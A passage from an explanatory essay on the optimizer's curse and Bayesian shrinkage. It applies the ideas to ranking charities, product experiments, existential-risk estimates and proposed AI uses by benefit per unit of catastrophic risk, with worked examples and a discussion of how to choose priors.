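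Part of that 30 billion is real and part is noise. On average, each part's share equals its share of the variance, as with the benefit and risk errors in a ratio. Here the two variances are equal, so on average 15 billion is real and 15 billion is noise. Subtracting the noise from the estimate of 50 billion gives a best guess of 35 billion. This is the posterior mean, the average true value of uses in the group that would get an estimate of 50 billion.

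The general formula is:

- posterior mean = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean
- w = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

The true variance is the variance of the true values in the prior. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5 billion, the weight w would be 100/125, or 0.8, and the posterior mean would be 44 billion. With a standard deviation of 20 billion, the weight would be 0.2 and the posterior mean 26 billion. The true value is still uncertain after the correction, with a variance of w times the noise variance, which gives a standard deviation of about 7 billion in the original example.

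The weight depends only on the ratio of the spread of the estimation errors to the spread of the true values, as titotal points out in *The best cause will disappoint you*. If one group of projects has estimates twice as noisy as another's, but its true values are also twice as spread out, the estimates in both groups should get the same weight.

### Why the winner needs no second correction

The top-ranked use might seem to need a further reduction because someone selected it. If the prior and the noise level are right, it doesn't. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof:

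1. The decision-maker chooses after seeing the estimates, so the estimates determine which use wins.
2. For any particular set of estimates, the winner's true value is on average equal to its posterior mean, because that is how the posterior mean is defined.
3. This holds for every possible set of estimates, so it also holds on average over all of them. The average disappointment is zero.

Raw estimates fail because they are right on average for a given true value, but the decision-maker knows only the estimate. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's name for the remedy, "proper conditioning". It means averaging over what is still unknown when the choice is made.

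*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that no other way of choosing from the same estimates does better on average than picking the use with the highest posterior mean. Whatever the estimates are, that use has the highest average true value.

The proof applies to benefit and risk separately. If a decision-maker accepts uses by a rule that combines them, the total risk of the accepted uses will still equal, on average, the sum of their posterior mean risks. But each posterior mean must account for every estimate that influenced the choice. If the errors in benefit and risk are correlated, for instance, the benefit estimate contains information about the risk.

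Another commenter objects that the adjusted figures are also estimates, so the same problem could arise again. The proof rules this out when the prior is right, but some of the curse returns when the prior is wrong. Suppose ten uses have true values with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in their estimates also has a standard deviation of 1. Without correction, the winner's estimate is too high by 1.09 on average. If the decision-maker thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 3, the weight on each estimate will be 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the winner's adjusted estimate will still be too high by 0.87 on average.

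Shrunk estimates can be free of the curse even when the prior is very wide and shrinkage hardly changes them. This is because a wide prior amounts to a belief that the options differ enormously. If they did, noise would hardly ever change which one came first, and there would be almost no curse to remove.

The proof also assumes that each use appears only once in the ranking. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, say that a company can use ordinary posterior means if it tests many different product changes and launches the best ones, but not if it tests a single change many times and looks only at the tests that went well.

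A regulator's correction also depends on whether the developer selected among different uses or among analyses of the same use. Suppose a developer analyses ten different uses once each and submits only the one with the best estimate. Ordinary shrinkage is correct even if the regulator never sees the other nine, as long as the prior describes all ten uses and not just the kind that developers submit. But suppose the developer pays for ten separate analyses of one use and submits only the most favourable. If the true values and the noise have the same standard deviation, the regulator's posterior mean will still be too favourable by 0.77 of that standard deviation on average. To correct this, the regulator needs to see the other nine analyses, or at least to know that they exist.

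### When shrinkage changes the order

If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinkage moves each one the same proportion of the way toward the prior mean. The top estimate falls but the ranking stays the same, so the decision-maker makes the same choice with a more accurate forecast.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the noise can rank a worse option above a better one. titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half were "grounded", with noise of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with noise of 200. The speculative charities were no better on average, but the top speculative charity had a higher raw estimate than the top grounded one 93% of the time. Choosing between these two by raw estimate picked the worse one about 70% of the time.

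The formula gives grounded estimates a weight of 0.8 and speculative ones a weight of 0.2, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. After this correction, a grounded charity ranked first 90% of the time, and the choice was right about 75% of the time. Choosing by the corrected figures also saved more lives on average than always choosing the top grounded charity, because a speculative charity occasionally had the highest estimate even after correction.

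### Shrinking an estimate of risk

Errors in small probabilities tend to multiply, so the formula applies to the logarithm of the risk. The weighted average then gives the posterior median, a figure that the true risk is equally likely to be above or below. A risk budget requires the expected risk, which is higher than the median when errors are lognormal:

expected risk = posterior median × e^(v/2)

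Here v is the variance that remains in the natural logarithm of the risk, or w times the noise variance.

In the four-use example, drug design had an estimated risk of 0.1 chances per million and tutoring had 1. Suppose the prior for AI uses has a median of 10 per million, and one standard deviation is a factor of 10. Drug design is a new kind of use, so the noise in its estimate is a factor of 10. Tutoring is familiar, so the noise in its estimate is only a factor of 2. These figures are all invented.

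For drug design:

1. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so the true variance and the noise variance are both 5.30. The weight is 0.5.
2. The posterior median is halfway between 0.1 and 10 on a logarithmic scale, which is 1 per million.
3. The remaining variance is 2.65. Half of that is 1.33, and e^1.33 is about 3.8, so the expected risk is 3.8 per million.

For tutoring, the noise variance is only 0.48, so the weight is 0.92. The posterior median is 1.2 per million, the remaining variance is 0.44, and the expected risk is 1.5 per million. Tutoring now looks safer than drug design, although its original estimate was ten times higher.

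The table repeats this calculation for all four uses, treating software repair as familiar and automated AI research as new. The ratios are in billions of dollars of benefit per one-in-a-million risk, and the benefits are assumed to be exact.

| Use | Estimated risk | Noise (factor) | Posterior median | Expected risk | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug design | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 200 | 5.3 |
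| Tutoring | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 20 | 13 |
| Software repair | 5 | 2 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Automated AI research | 50 | 10 | 22 | 84 | 2 | 1.2 |

Drug design falls from first place to third. Shrinking the median alone would leave it just ahead of tutoring, because its posterior median is still slightly lower. The remaining uncertainty moves it behind tutoring by multiplying its figure by 3.8 and tutoring's by only 1.25. Drug design would stay ahead of tutoring if its noise were below a factor of about 6.

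Shrinkage can raise the expected risk even when it lowers the median, as it does for automated AI research. The estimated risk of 50 is above the prior median of 10, so shrinkage lowers the median to 22. But the prior is so wide that its mean is 142, and the expected risk ends up between 50 and 142. All these results depend on the choice of prior, which is open to dispute.

### Tests with no failures

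The method above can't correct a risk estimate of exactly zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. But a zero often comes from counting failures in a test, and a prior can be applied directly to the count.

Suppose developers test two safeguards meant to stop an AI system from helping someone make a biological weapon. The first has no failures in 100 trials, and the second has three failures in a million. Ranking them by observed failure rate puts the first ahead. At 95% confidence, though, the first safeguard's true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, while the second's is no more than about 8 per million.

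For counts like these, a convenient kind of prior (a beta distribution) works like a record of earlier trials:

expected failure rate = (prior failures + observed failures) / (prior trials + observed trials)

If analysts, before seeing the data, treat every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the effect is the same as adding two trials with one failure to each safeguard's record. The first safeguard's expected failure rate is then 1/102, or about 1%, and the second's is 4 per million, which makes the second about 2,500 times safer.

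That prior is very pessimistic, since its average failure rate is 50%. Suppose instead that experience with similar safeguards is equivalent to one failure in 100,000 trials, an average rate of 10 per million. The first safeguard then has an expected rate of 1/100,100, still almost exactly 10 per million, and the second has 4/1,100,000, or 3.6 per million. The hundred trials make up only 0.1% of the first safeguard's combined record, and the million trials make up 91% of the second's. The first safeguard would need about 175,000 trials without a failure to match the second.

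A sufficiently optimistic prior keeps the naive order. If the prior is equivalent to one failure in ten million trials, the expected failure rates are 0.1 per million for the first safeguard and 0.36 per million for the second. The first safeguard then ranks higher because of the prior rather than the hundred tests it passed.

### Estimating the prior from the estimates

An analyst with a large pool of estimates can estimate the prior from the pool itself, a method called empirical Bayes. The pool's average serves as the prior mean, and its spread helps show how much the true values vary. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a simple version. If errors are independent of true values, subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the estimates gives the variance of the true values. For example, if the logarithms of the estimated ratios have a variance of 3.5 and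 the noise variance is 2.5, the logarithms of the true ratios have a variance of 1.

This works badly for a short list. With ten uses and these variances, the variance of the estimates would fall below the noise variance by chance about 30% of the time. The subtraction then gives a negative number, which the analyst replaces with zero, and every use gets the same posterior mean. With a hundred uses, this would happen only about 1% of the time. Berman and colleagues add that shrinking toward the pool's average can underrate an option that really is far better than the rest.

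The noise variance has to come from another source. In a randomised experiment, researchers can estimate it from the variation between participants. For the kind of estimates used in cost-effectiveness rankings, titotal notes that nobody directly observes the true values or the errors, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread reflects real differences. A partial solution would be to have two teams estimate every use separately. If their errors are independent, the covariance between the two sets of estimates equals the true variance. But if both teams overlook the same danger in the same use, their shared error will be counted as a real difference between uses.

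Empirical Bayes also cannot detect an error that raises or lowers every estimate in the pool equally. Such an error shifts the pool's average by the same amount, so shrinkage pulls the estimates toward the wrong value.

### Meta's experiments

Online companies are in a better position to use empirical Bayes because they run thousands of randomised experiments comparing versions of their products. Mudd and colleagues at Meta use past experiments to estimate how much the true effects of product changes vary. They then shrink each new result toward zero.

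Ordinary shrinkage gives equally noisy estimates the same weight. Mudd and colleagues found that this shrank the estimates too much for the few changes with large effects, so their "hybrid" method adjusts the prior for each experiment. It sets the prior variance to a quarter of the sum of the squared estimate and the variance from past experiments. A larger estimate therefore gets a wider prior and loses a smaller share of its value. The table shows the effect when the noise variance and the variance from past experiments are both 1.

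| Raw estimate | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.62 |

Mudd and colleagues tested the methods on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. On average, the raw estimates missed the repeat result by 1.280 thousandths. Ordinary shrinkage reduced this error by 12%, to 1.121, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it by 21%, to 1.012. Because the repeat results also contain noise that no method could predict, both methods probably removed a larger share of the avoidable error than these percentages suggest.

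In simulations with a correct prior, ordinary shrinkage removed the bias from selection entirely, however strict the threshold for launching a change. It did much worse when the prior was wrong, and if the true effects had a heavy enough tail, it was less accurate than making no correction. It also shrank estimates too far when the company had selected changes on two related measures, such as clicks and revenue, but used only one of them in the correction. A change that did well on clicks was likely to be good for revenue too, and a correction based on revenue alone left out that evidence.

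The hybrid method suits Meta because a few changes have large effects and the noise in a large randomised experiment follows a bell curve, so an extreme result is probably real. In estimates of AI risk, the errors may well have the heavy tail instead. An extremely low estimate would then deserve less trust than a moderate one, and a method that left extreme estimates almost unchanged would leave uncorrected the errors that most damage a ranking. The hybrid method also sets each estimate's prior using the estimate itself, so the proof that posterior means need no further correction doesn't strictly apply.

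### Corrections that need no prior

The simplest alternative is to select with one set of data and estimate with another, the safeguard that came up in the refugee-matching dispute. For AI uses, a decision-maker could pick the use that one team rates highest and take a second, independent team's estimate as the forecast. That forecast is right on average if the second team is unbiased.

The drawback is that the choice relies on only half the data. Suppose the true difference between two options equals one standard error of the difference measured with all the data. The decision-maker then picks the worse option 16% of the time with all the data and 24% of the time with half. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results, but a different option may win in each half, in which case the average describes neither option.

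A regulator could limit the cost by ordering a second analysis only for the uses that rank highest. But if it rejects a use because the second analysis is unfavourable and moves on to the next, the second analysis becomes part of the selection, and the estimates for the uses it accepts will again tend to be too favourable.

Another method, the parametric bootstrap, estimates the curse by simulation. The analyst treats the estimates as the true values, adds fresh noise, picks a winner, and records how much its simulated estimate exceeds its starting value. After repeating this many times, the analyst subtracts the average excess from the real winner's estimate. Gelman, Rogard and Lu proposed this alongside a Bayesian solution in a 2007 paper, working independently of Smith and Winkler. The simplest version tends to correct too little when the options are close, because noise makes the estimates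 more spread out than the true values, so the simulated options are further apart than the real ones.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) corrects the winner's estimate for having been selected as the highest. If the runner-up's estimate is 2.0, the winner's must be above 2.0, so its possible values follow a bell curve with everything below 2.0 cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the winner's observed estimate would be the median of that distribution. It is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true values are.

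The correction depends heavily on the winner's lead. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the runner-up's estimate is 2.0. A winning estimate of 5.0 barely changes, because that option would have won with almost any error. A winning estimate of 2.5 drops to about 1.4, and one of 2.1 drops to about −4.7, which is absurd if the runner-up is probably worth about 2. Confidence intervals can become extremely wide when the lead is this small, so Andrews and colleagues also developed a hybrid method that limits their width.

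They applied their methods to a field experiment on charitable giving that gave groups of donors different offers to match their gifts. The corrected estimates for the best-performing offer were below the bottom of the usual confidence interval. In simulations based on American data about which neighbourhoods help children earn more as adults, empirical Bayes reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it. This kind of empirical Bayes assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve, and it fully corrects the curse only if they do.

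Ishihara and Kurisu (2024), in *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice*, keep the weighted average but choose the weight without a prior. They assume only that no group's true effect differs from the average by more than some limit, and pick the weight that minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss from wrong choices. Setting the limit still requires a judgement about how much true effects can vary, much as choosing a prior does.

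Berman and colleagues compared all these kinds of methods in simulations and found that the best one depends on what the decision-maker wants. When two options are equally or almost equally good, cross-fitting gives the least biased forecast for the chosen option. When one is clearly better, the raw estimate does best on every measure, because there is little bias to remove and correcting for it adds noise.

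They also ran simulations designed to resemble experiments on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, and assumed that 82% of the changes had no effect. With few options, Bayesian shrinkage had the smallest average squared error, while bootstrap corrections did better as the number of options grew towards ten. But choosing the option with the highest raw estimate led to the smallest loss from picking the wrong option, however many options there were.

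Shrinkage improved the forecasts but not the choices in the simulated experiments because they split visitors evenly between the options. This made the estimates about equally noisy, so shrinkage couldn't improve their order. Shrinkage also helps with the choice when the estimates are unequally noisy, as they are for titotal's charities and the four AI uses.

### GiveWell's deworming discount

GiveWell, which recommends charities, applies a rough version of shrinkage to programmes that treat children for intestinal worms. A randomised trial in Kenya found that treated children earned and consumed about 11% more as adults. GiveWell thought an effect of around 1% was more plausible, based on deworming's health effects and other possible causes of higher income (Cohen 2023, *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*). Its best guess after considering the trial was about 1.4%, so it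 multiplied the trial's result by 0.13.

The 0.13 differs from the weight in the shrinkage formula because GiveWell's prior mean is 1%, not zero. The trial moved the best guess by only about 0.4 percentage points of the 10-point gap between the prior and the result, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.04. With normal distributions, that would mean the trial's noise was almost five times the spread of plausible true effects. GiveWell didn't calculate the 0.13 this way. Cohen calls the method informal and says it depends on subjective judgements.

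Cohen also shrank the estimates from the trial's three follow-up surveys separately, in case the effect changes over time. The estimated effects on the logarithm of income or consumption were 0.234 after about 10 years, 0.185 after 15 and 0.066 after 20. The adjusted effects were about 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%. The largest effect was about three and a half times the smallest before shrinkage, but only about a quarter larger afterwards.

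titotal reports that GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse, partly because the spreads are so hard to estimate, and that it believes its close scrutiny of programmes already reduces the problem. titotal thinks a further correction on top of the 0.13 would count the same luck twice, but worries that GiveWell assesses each programme in isolation and ignores its own selection among them. Assessing programmes separately is not a mistake in itself, since correct posterior means need no adjustment for selection. The worry is justified if GiveWell discounts deworming heavily but leaves other noisy estimates closer to face value, because those programmes would then have an unfair advantage in the ranking.

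## Which prior suits AI risks, and does it raise or lower the estimates?

GiveWell's prior lowered its estimate for deworming because the trial's result was far above what GiveWell would have expected. A prior lowers a risk estimate that is high for its kind and raises one that is low. Ranking AI uses by benefit per unit of risk mostly selects low estimates of risk, which a sensible prior would usually raise. But people also rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity, and that ranking selects high estimates.

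### Two ends of the same list

Suppose ten uses each have a true risk of one in a million, and one standard deviation of error in the estimates is a factor of 4.5. The highest estimate will typically be about 10 per million and the lowest about 0.1. Someone looking for the most dangerous use, perhaps to decide where to add safeguards, will pick the highest and overestimate its risk about tenfold, while someone looking for the safest use to permit will pick the lowest and underestimate its risk by the same factor.

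One prior corrects both mistakes. If analysts know that uses of this kind carry a risk of about one per million, they will lower the estimate of 10 and raise the estimate of 0.1, whatever the list is for. But a rule of thumb learned at one end of the list makes estimates at the other end worse. A regulator who had learned from rankings of threats to divide every risk estimate by ten would put the safest-looking use at 0.01 per million, a hundred times too low.

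Both kinds of selection can bias a single estimate. Suppose analysts estimate the total risk from AI and then drug design's share of it. The total is probably too high if they are studying AI because it came top in a ranking of threats, and the share is probably too low if they singled out drug design because its share looked small. The two errors may partly cancel in drug design's estimated risk, but only the error in the share affects its rank, because an inflated total raises every use's risk by the same factor.

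### A simulated ranking of threats

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated a researcher who estimates how likely each of 100 threats is to wipe out humanity and then picks the largest. The simulation has four steps:

1. Draw each threat's true probability from a power law with a floor of one in ten million. One threat in ten is above one in a million, one in a hundred is above one in 100,000, and so on.
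2. Multiply each true probability by a lognormal error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so that about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Round any estimate above 100% down to 100%.
3. Find the threat with the highest estimate, and divide that estimate by the threat's true probability.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.

In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of one in five million. Across all runs, the median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

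The power law is borrowed from disasters such as earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, whose sizes roughly follow one over at least part of their range. The size of the errors is estimated from how much experts disagree. titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI experts surveyed on the chance of human extinction within five years gave answers ranging from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

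The overestimate grew with the number of threats, from a factor of about 1,000 with ten threats to about a million with a thousand threats. Each extra order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors multiplied the overestimate by about 100. Even when the researcher tended to underestimate every threat by a factor of 1,000, the estimate for the top-ranked threat was still about ten times too high.

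Another version repeated titotal's comparison of grounded and speculative charities, but with threats in place of charities. Estimates for the grounded half had errors of one order of magnitude, and estimates for the speculative half had errors of two. The true probabilities for both groups came from the same power law. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous. titotal compares this with the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. If AI estimates are much noisier than nuclear ones, noise alone could produce a gap that large. The comparison assumes that speculative threats are no more dangerous on average than grounded ones, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

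titotal argues that the result applies even to someone who has estimated only the risk from AI. In titotal's account, people ask for estimates of AI risk, and not of supervolcano risk, because somebody else had already ranked AI near the top. Anyone who shares the beliefs behind that ranking will also share its errors.

titotal is frank about the weak points. Nobody can check the true probabilities, and the power law is the assumption titotal considers most likely to be wrong. The evidence for it compares large earthquakes with small ones, not the danger of earthquakes with the danger of AI. The errors in the simulation are also independent of one another, which probably exaggerates the effect. titotal thinks published estimates are probably too high, perhaps by a great deal, but that the model is too crude to say by how much.

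### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

A rough calculation comes close to the factor of 60,000. The true probabilities in this power law have a standard deviation of 0.43 orders of magnitude, compared with 2 for the errors. The variances are 0.19 and 4, so error makes up about 95% of the variance in the estimates. The highest of a hundred estimates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 5.1 orders of magnitude. If 95% of that is error, the top estimate is too high by 4.9 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 80,000.

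So the result mostly reflects how much the errors vary compared with the true risks. Nearly all the true probabilities lie between one in ten million and one in 100,000, while the errors cover about eight orders of magnitude. A commenter, dan.pandori, raised this objection soon after the post appeared and thought the first range was much too small and the second probably too large. titotal then reran the simulation with a flatter power law and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude. In one run, the true risk from the most dangerous threat was ten million times that from the least dangerous. The median overestimate over many runs was still more than 100-fold.

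Less noise would make a bigger difference. If the true risks followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and the errors had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the threat with the highest estimate out of a hundred would be overestimated by a factor of only about 13. We can therefore be much more confident about the direction of the error than about its size.

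Moving the floor doesn't change the factor by which threats are overestimated, because it multiplies true probabilities and estimates alike, but it does change the corrected figure. In the original simulation, the top-ranked threat usually had a true probability of about one in a million. Raising the floor tenfold would raise that figure about tenfold, without any new evidence about the threats. Another commenter, Jack_S, objects that the model assumes there are almost no high-probability threats and doesn't include researchers learning from evidence. Jack_S also argues that many people independently identified AI as a danger, often before anyone ranked or quantified the threats.

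In this model, dividing an estimate by the median overestimate would also leave out most of the expected risk, which is what a risk budget depends on. Suppose the researcher puts a threat at 1%. Given the power law and the errors, the median for its true probability is about 0.34 per million, so by that measure the estimate is almost 30,000 times too high. But its expected probability is about 12 per million, which makes the estimate about 850 times too high. About 80% of the expected risk comes from a less than 1% chance that the true probability is above one in 10,000.

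In the same model, no threat has a risk below one in ten million, but the lowest of the hundred estimates is typically about three in a trillion, which is roughly 60,000 times too low. This figure also depends on the floor, and a floor is hard to defend for AI uses, since a spelling checker may carry almost no risk of catastrophe. However, one argument for raising very low estimates doesn't depend on any particular distribution of risks.

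### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

probability of catastrophe = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

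In their example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the risk given a flaw were one in ten thousand, the possibility of a flaw would still contribute 100 times the report's figure.

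Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it. If a report calls a catastrophe almost certain, its readers should give it a lower probability than the report does. Very low estimates go up because they are so close to zero that almost any probability that applies if the argument fails will be higher. The effect is negligible for moderate risks. Adding one in 100,000 to a risk of 10% gives 10.001%, but adding it to a risk of one in 100,000 doubles that risk.

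The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. In physics, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

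Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk that an American collider would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed somewhere. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, and physicists had overlooked that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom published a correction five years after the collider started running.

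The corrected analysis put the annual risk below one in a trillion, lower than the original bound. So a flaw in a safety argument shows that the original figure deserved less confidence than its size suggested, but doesn't show that the activity was dangerous.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below one in 10^40. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, that is hardly more reassuring than one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in ten thousand if it were, the total risk is about one in ten million with either figure.

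This floor under the estimates would change a ranking by ratio. An estimated risk of one in a billion was enough to lift a use worth only one billion dollars a year above drug design. If a flawed argument could add 0.1 chances per million to the estimated risk of each use, the minor use's ratio would fall from 1,000 to about 10. Drug design's risk would only double, to 0.2 per million, so its ratio would halve to 100 and it would rank above the minor use.

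Lognormal shrinkage has no such floor, so the corrected risk keeps falling toward zero as the estimate falls. With the prior from the earlier example (a median of 10 per million, with a factor of 10 for both the spread and the noise), an estimate of one in a billion becomes an expected risk of 0.38 per million, and an estimate of one in a trillion becomes 0.012 per million. The flaw formula would leave both at about 0.1 per million. For safety arguments, the flaw formula seems more sensible at this extreme, because an analyst who has overlooked a route to catastrophe can arrive at any number.

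Better arguments can lower the floor. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, both fail only one time in a million. If the risk when both fail is still one in ten thousand, the contribution from flaws drops from one in ten million to one in ten billion. The later safety analysis for the Geneva collider has this structure. It argues that any black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would keep their electric charge, and that stable, uncharged ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Two safety arguments for an AI use would help as much only if they didn't share an assumption, such as that the same safeguard works.

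The risk if the safety argument is flawed is hard to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give it. They calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought a figure that low needed its own argument. The risk given a flaw is in effect a prior, because it is the risk people would assign to the activity without the safety report.

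### Whether anyone can justify a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for using priors in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who give to a charity because several rough guesses, multiplied together, imply that it does an enormous amount of good per dollar. Such donors have no reason to prefer a careful estimate to a wild guess, and charities have no reason to publish details that might lower an estimate.

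The post's simplest example is BeerAdvocate, a website that adds ten imaginary reviews with the average score to each beer's real ones. The average was 3.66, so a beer with three five-star reviews gets 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70. Ten is a judgement call. Karnofsky recalls that when the site reduced the number, lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones at the top of the list.

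A prior is harder to choose for a charity than for a beer, because the average for beers is known. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general, and notes that nobody has the averages for any of them. He therefore recommends adjusting by informed intuition, since a formula would leave out much of what people know. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post and wrote in the comments that it was mainly useful for showing that unadjusted estimates are misleading. Using it for a precise correction would be much harder.

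Karnofsky and Ord disagreed in the comments about how to treat extreme claims. If the prior for an action's value is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims the action is worth X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also X, then the action's expected value is X / (X² + 1). An action claimed to be worth 10 has an expected value of about 0.1, and one claimed to be worth a million has an expected value of about a millionth. If every claim instead had a 0.01% chance of being exactly right, and the action was otherwise worth nothing, the action claimed to be worth a million would have an expected value of 100.

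Karnofsky thought that this second kind of discount only looks cautious, and that Ord's paper on low probabilities relied on it. The paper notes near its end that a one-in-a-billion estimate should rise about a hundredfold even if the paper's argument has a 90% chance of being wrong. Ord replied that priors are essential but that the right one in such cases is neither normal nor lognormal. He also said that he would raise a below-average estimate. Karnofsky and Ord agree that a very low risk estimate should be raised, but they disagree about the shape of the prior's tails, which determines by how much.

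Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the prior's spread can matter. Suppose a charity that appears to save a life for $100 is just inside the best 5% of its kind. A typical charity then needs about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but only about $260 if they span one. Barry later added that the $100 figure itself needed adjusting, which this calculation left out.

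*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Chris Smith, 2019) objects to the whole approach of correcting estimates with a prior. Smith spent two and a half years at GiveWell, mostly in charge of its main cost-effectiveness analyses. He borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something nobody has. A Bayesian correction works well for an organisation with plenty of past estimates and measured results. Without these, the analyst has to invent the prior, which may be harder than answering the original question.

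Smith gives two examples of what he calls "hazy" probabilities. One atheist might put the chance that an all-powerful god exists at 10%, another at 1% and another at 0.001%, and none could explain why their figure wasn't half as large. Smith himself first guessed that the chance of simulating a whole human brain within his lifetime was one in 10,000, then one in 100, and then one in 1,000 as a compromise. He thinks that assuming all possibilities are equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because ignorance is not a probability distribution. He also criticises Karnofsky's reliance on intuition, arguing that anyone who could describe their prior could do the calculation, and that anyone who can't is practising ordinary critical thinking and shouldn't call it Bayesian.

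*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* similarly criticizes forecasts of human extinction from AI. But it accepts that governments have to set priorities, and that if they wait for concrete evidence, they could act too late.

Smith is right that no one can defend a precise correction for most AI uses. But ranking uses by their raw estimates gives the same result as choosing a prior so wide that noise hardly matters, which is one of the least plausible priors for a risk of a few chances per million. As titotal points out, ranking by intuition instead of a calculated figure adds another way for the ranking to be wrong. But titotal also concedes that a badly chosen correction adds errors and could make matters worse.

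Deliberately vague priors are a common compromise, but a prior that is too wide only partly corrects the optimizer's curse. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests Smith and Winkler's remedy, a hierarchical prior, which treats the prior's average or spread as uncertain and uses the estimates to help determine it.

Chris Smith recommends three practices rather than a formula: favouring options that look good under several different models, testing models where results come quickly, and learning more about the subject. All three reduce noise, and an analyst can combine them with a prior. They don't remove the selection effect, because the option that looks best under the most models may also have been lucky, especially if the models share assumptions.

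### Choosing a reference class

A prior for a new AI use has to come from a group of comparable things, called a reference class, and several classes are possible. In the four-use example, drug design had a benefit of 20 billion dollars and an estimated risk of 0.1 chances per million, for a ratio of 200. The table shows how three reference classes change that ratio. The median of 6.3 for the other uses is the average, on a logarithmic scale, of the estimates for tutoring, software repair and automated AI research. The other two medians are invented. The spread within each class and the noise both have a standard deviation of a factor of 10.

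| Reference class | Median risk in the class (per million) | Drug design's expected risk (per million) | Drug design's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier software | 0.001 | 0.04 | 530 |
| Other uses of the same model | 6.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Dangerous technologies | 100 | 12 | 1.7 |

Drug design looks even better than its raw estimate suggests if the prior comes from earlier software, but if it comes from dangerous technologies, drug design's expected risk would be twice the whole risk budget of 6.1 chances per million. The spread of the class matters less here than its median. If the class had a median of 10 per million, as in the earlier example, a spread of a factor of 3 would give drug design an expected risk of 7.0 per million, a factor of 10 would give 3.8, and a factor of 100 would give 2.1.

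Each class has a flaw. Earlier software has a long record without a catastrophe, but most of it couldn't have helped anyone cause one. Dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons or virus engineering have the relevant kind of power, but people chose them for this class because they had turned out to be dangerous. The class leaves out technologies that caused alarm and proved harmless, so it probably overstates the risk. Other uses of the same model are the closest match because they share its abilities and safeguards. But their risks are also estimates, so if analysts have misjudged the model, the prior will contain the same mistake.

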